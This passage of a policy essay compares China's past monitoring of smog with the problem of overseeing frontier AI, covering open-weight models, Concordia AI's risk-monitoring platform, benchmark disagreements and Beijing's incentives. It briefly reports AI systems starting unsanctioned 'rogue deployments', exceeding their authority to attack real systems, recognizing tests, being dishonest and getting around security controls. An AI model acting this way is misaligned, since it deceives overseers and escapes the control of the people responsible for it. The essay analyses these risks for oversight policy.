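This makes the comparison with smog less worrying. The central government could assign a permanent team to each leading developer, much as the American proposal would place independent examiners inside companies. It can also deal with companies directly rather than through mayors. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

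Supervision gets harder once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and modify this "open-weight" model, and neither the developer nor a regulator can recall it. According to Cheung and Wang, people have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A regulator could supervise Alibaba closely and still know very little about most of those derivatives.

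A developer might also conceal a model while training it. The forum essay describes a laboratory that trains several models on grey-market chips, keeps each below the size that requires a licence, and then merges them into something much more powerful. Merging small models would probably not work as well as training one large model. A simpler problem is that the computers may be abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that the most advanced Chinese models still largely rely on foreign chips accessed through offshore partners. A Chinese regulator could not automatically collect records from a data centre in another country.

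### Danger before release

A factory pollutes the air around it whenever it runs, so a monitor outside the fence can detect the pollution. An AI model can become dangerous inside its developer's computers, before the public can use it. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

From March to June 2026, evaluators examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

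China's filing system would miss this danger because it exempts models used only in-house. A developer could pass every test at launch even if the riskiest period was the months before. METR's work shows that outsiders can examine unreleased models, but these four companies gave it access voluntarily.

### No scrubber for loss of control

A company that wants to make an advanced AI model safe can't buy an equivalent of the scrubber that removes pollutants from a power plant's exhaust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the mechanisms for controlling a model's behaviour as "brittle" and says they have not yet provided meaningful assurance of safety. Monitoring mainly helps detect problems and does not directly reduce the risk. In the simple model of misreporting, lying increases when real cuts are expensive, so this difference is a serious disadvantage for AI safety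 targets.

This objection is weaker for targets on misuse. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch some of the requests that get through. These methods are imperfect, but a company that works harder on them can usually get better results.

Ordinary security measures can also limit what an AI agent can do. Hu points out that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting it, and recommends isolating networks, giving agents as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person to confirm actions that involve money, important data or industrial equipment. An inspector could check all of these measures. They would not make the model itself trustworthy, and a capable one might find a way around them, but a government that wanted a scored target could sensibly start with them.

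Chinese developers told Graylin that American limits on chip exports leave them with less computing power for safety tests, which makes them more likely to cut corners. They have an interest in saying this because they want more chips, but the argument is plausible. A company short of computing power has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

### What could serve as AI's satellite?

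Open-weight models are the closest AI comes to the independent check that satellites provided on China's pollution figures. Researchers can run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions or switch on a stricter filter.

This works unusually well for China because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Hedlin cites a British government estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, so the tests cover models capable enough to matter.

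But many models remain out of reach:

| Type of model | Who can test it | What a test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, such as Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough computing power | Anything that happened before release, and later changes by users |
| Hosted only, such as ByteDance's Doubao | Anyone with an account | Filters that differ between accounts, and unannounced updates |
| Unreleased | Only people whom the developer lets in | Whatever the developer does not show them |

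Testing an open-weight model is therefore more like examining a car after the manufacturer has sold it than like monitoring pollution by satellite. By the time the test finds a dangerous ability, people already have the model. A good result may not apply to the company's hosted service, which can run a different version with different filters. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) notes that even a careful test may not predict what a model will do in ordinary use. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

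Beijing could also restrict open-weight releases. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that continued government support for open-weight models was not guaranteed. At a roundtable convened by China's highest court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Companies could release basic models after a filing, while frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. In principle, companies could not openly release core technology that affects national security.

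Such a rule might be wise, because it could keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. But outsiders could then test only the models that the government considered safe enough to release. The plan is still only a proposal. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would end open releases, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued.

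### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, has built the closest thing China has to an independent monitoring network for catastrophic AI risk. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025.

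Concordia runs existing benchmarks on the models in four areas. Some benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as exploiting software flaws, and feed into a Capability Score. Others measure safeguards, such as refusing harmful questions, and feed into a Safety Score. The models of most concern combine high capability with low safety. Concordia also calculates a Risk Index for each area, and the highest value on record rose in all four over the year:

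| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

Concordia published unfavorable findings about Chinese companies, including a steep rise in biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan models. It reported that risk stayed low in every area for the American GPT and Claude families. It also found that open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, but had notably lower safety scores for biological risks.

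Without a common unit, the number of models that pass a safety target can depend heavily on the benchmark. Two benchmarks measured how often models refused harmful questions about biology. On SciKnowEval, 40 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the questions, but on SOSBench-Bio only 15 percent did. A regulator that set an 80 percent pass mark would fail 60 percent of the models on SciKnowEval and 85 percent on SOSBench-Bio, so companies would lobby for SciKnowEval.

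Loss of control is even harder to measure. One of Concordia's indicators is MASK, a test of whether a model is honest. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia considers dishonesty an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but an honest model could still be difficult to control. The 50 percent rise is therefore based on indirect signs and doesn't mean that loss of control became 50 percent more likely.

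Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 29 May that, by early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. One would expect this if developers had partial remedies for misuse but no equivalent of a smokestack scrubber for loss of control. Commercial and legal pressure could have had the same effect, since a company is more likely to get into trouble over a chatbot that explains how to make a poison than over poor loss-of-control safety.

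In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This change was much larger than the one in the first report, but Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. Unless it recalculated the older scores with the new method, part of the rise could come from the change in method.

No promotion or licence is known to depend on these scores, so developers have little reason to game them. That would change if a regulator adopted the platform. Developers could easily train their models on the benchmarks, since many of the questions are public.

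Concordia also works with at least one developer, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). In November 2026 the two jointly published a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, according to the list of contributors in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Working together may well improve Zhipu's safety practices, but it could also make it awkward for Concordia to publish a bad result about the company. NASA had no such difficulty with Chinese mayors when it measured air pollution by satellite.

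The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has more technical resources. It published new risk tests, including tests for loss of control, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). But the laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it could demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions.

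### Does Beijing want to know?

Better measurement of smog depended on the central government wanting accurate figures, both to answer public anger and to know whether mayors were obeying.

There is evidence that Beijing also wants to know about AI risks. In his commentary, published by the state news agency, Hu, an official of a state institute, disclosed that CAICT had reproduced cases in which leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. He called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and new tests after major updates, so that safety requirements would be put into practice. The government would be unlikely to allow such a publication if it wanted to suppress the subject.

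President Xi Jinping also spoke about AI safety in Shanghai in July 2026, and a leading AI safety researcher later joked to Triolo that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a November 2025 government white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and people close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice it means security and control of information. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that set out six categories of AI risk. Chen began with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He wanted better risk monitoring, stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology,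 but not slower development.

Lee argues that the main tension in Chinese policy is between control and speed. The CAC and the security ministry care most about control, while the planning and industry ministries want rapid adoption. Researchers who study catastrophic risks appear to have much less influence than either side. AI Frontiers notes that the Party called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024, but that the China AI Safety and Development Association, created in 2025, does not supervise anyone.

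Beijing also has more to lose from bad news about AI than from a bad air-quality reading in Linfen. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, which Graylin describes as a national champion. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Open-weight models help China compensate for its shortage of chips, because developers around the world improve them. An official finding that one of these models was dangerous would hurt that strategy and give foreign governments a reason to ban the model.

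When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". This is only limited evidence that China opposes testing its models, because a government can reject a slowdown and still want tests. President Trump also opposed restraint, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

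The Chinese government may want accurate information without wanting to publish it. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results. The government could require companies to send it such results in secret, and could then act on them. But much of what is known about falsified pollution figures comes from outside researchers who had access to the data. If only the regulator saw the AI results, nobody else could tell whether companies had deceived it or whether it had deliberately ignored what they reported.

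The forum essay goes further and predicts that China's leaders might abandon an AI treaty once the country could make its own advanced chips. Giving the central government more control over local governments would not help then, because the central government itself would be breaking the rules.

Beijing's interest in accurate information probably also depends on the risk. Graylin expects Chinese officials to be more receptive to proposals about criminals or terrorists misusing AI than to proposals about AI escaping human control. They may therefore want accurate information about misuse first, and tests and safeguards are already better for misuse than for loss of control.
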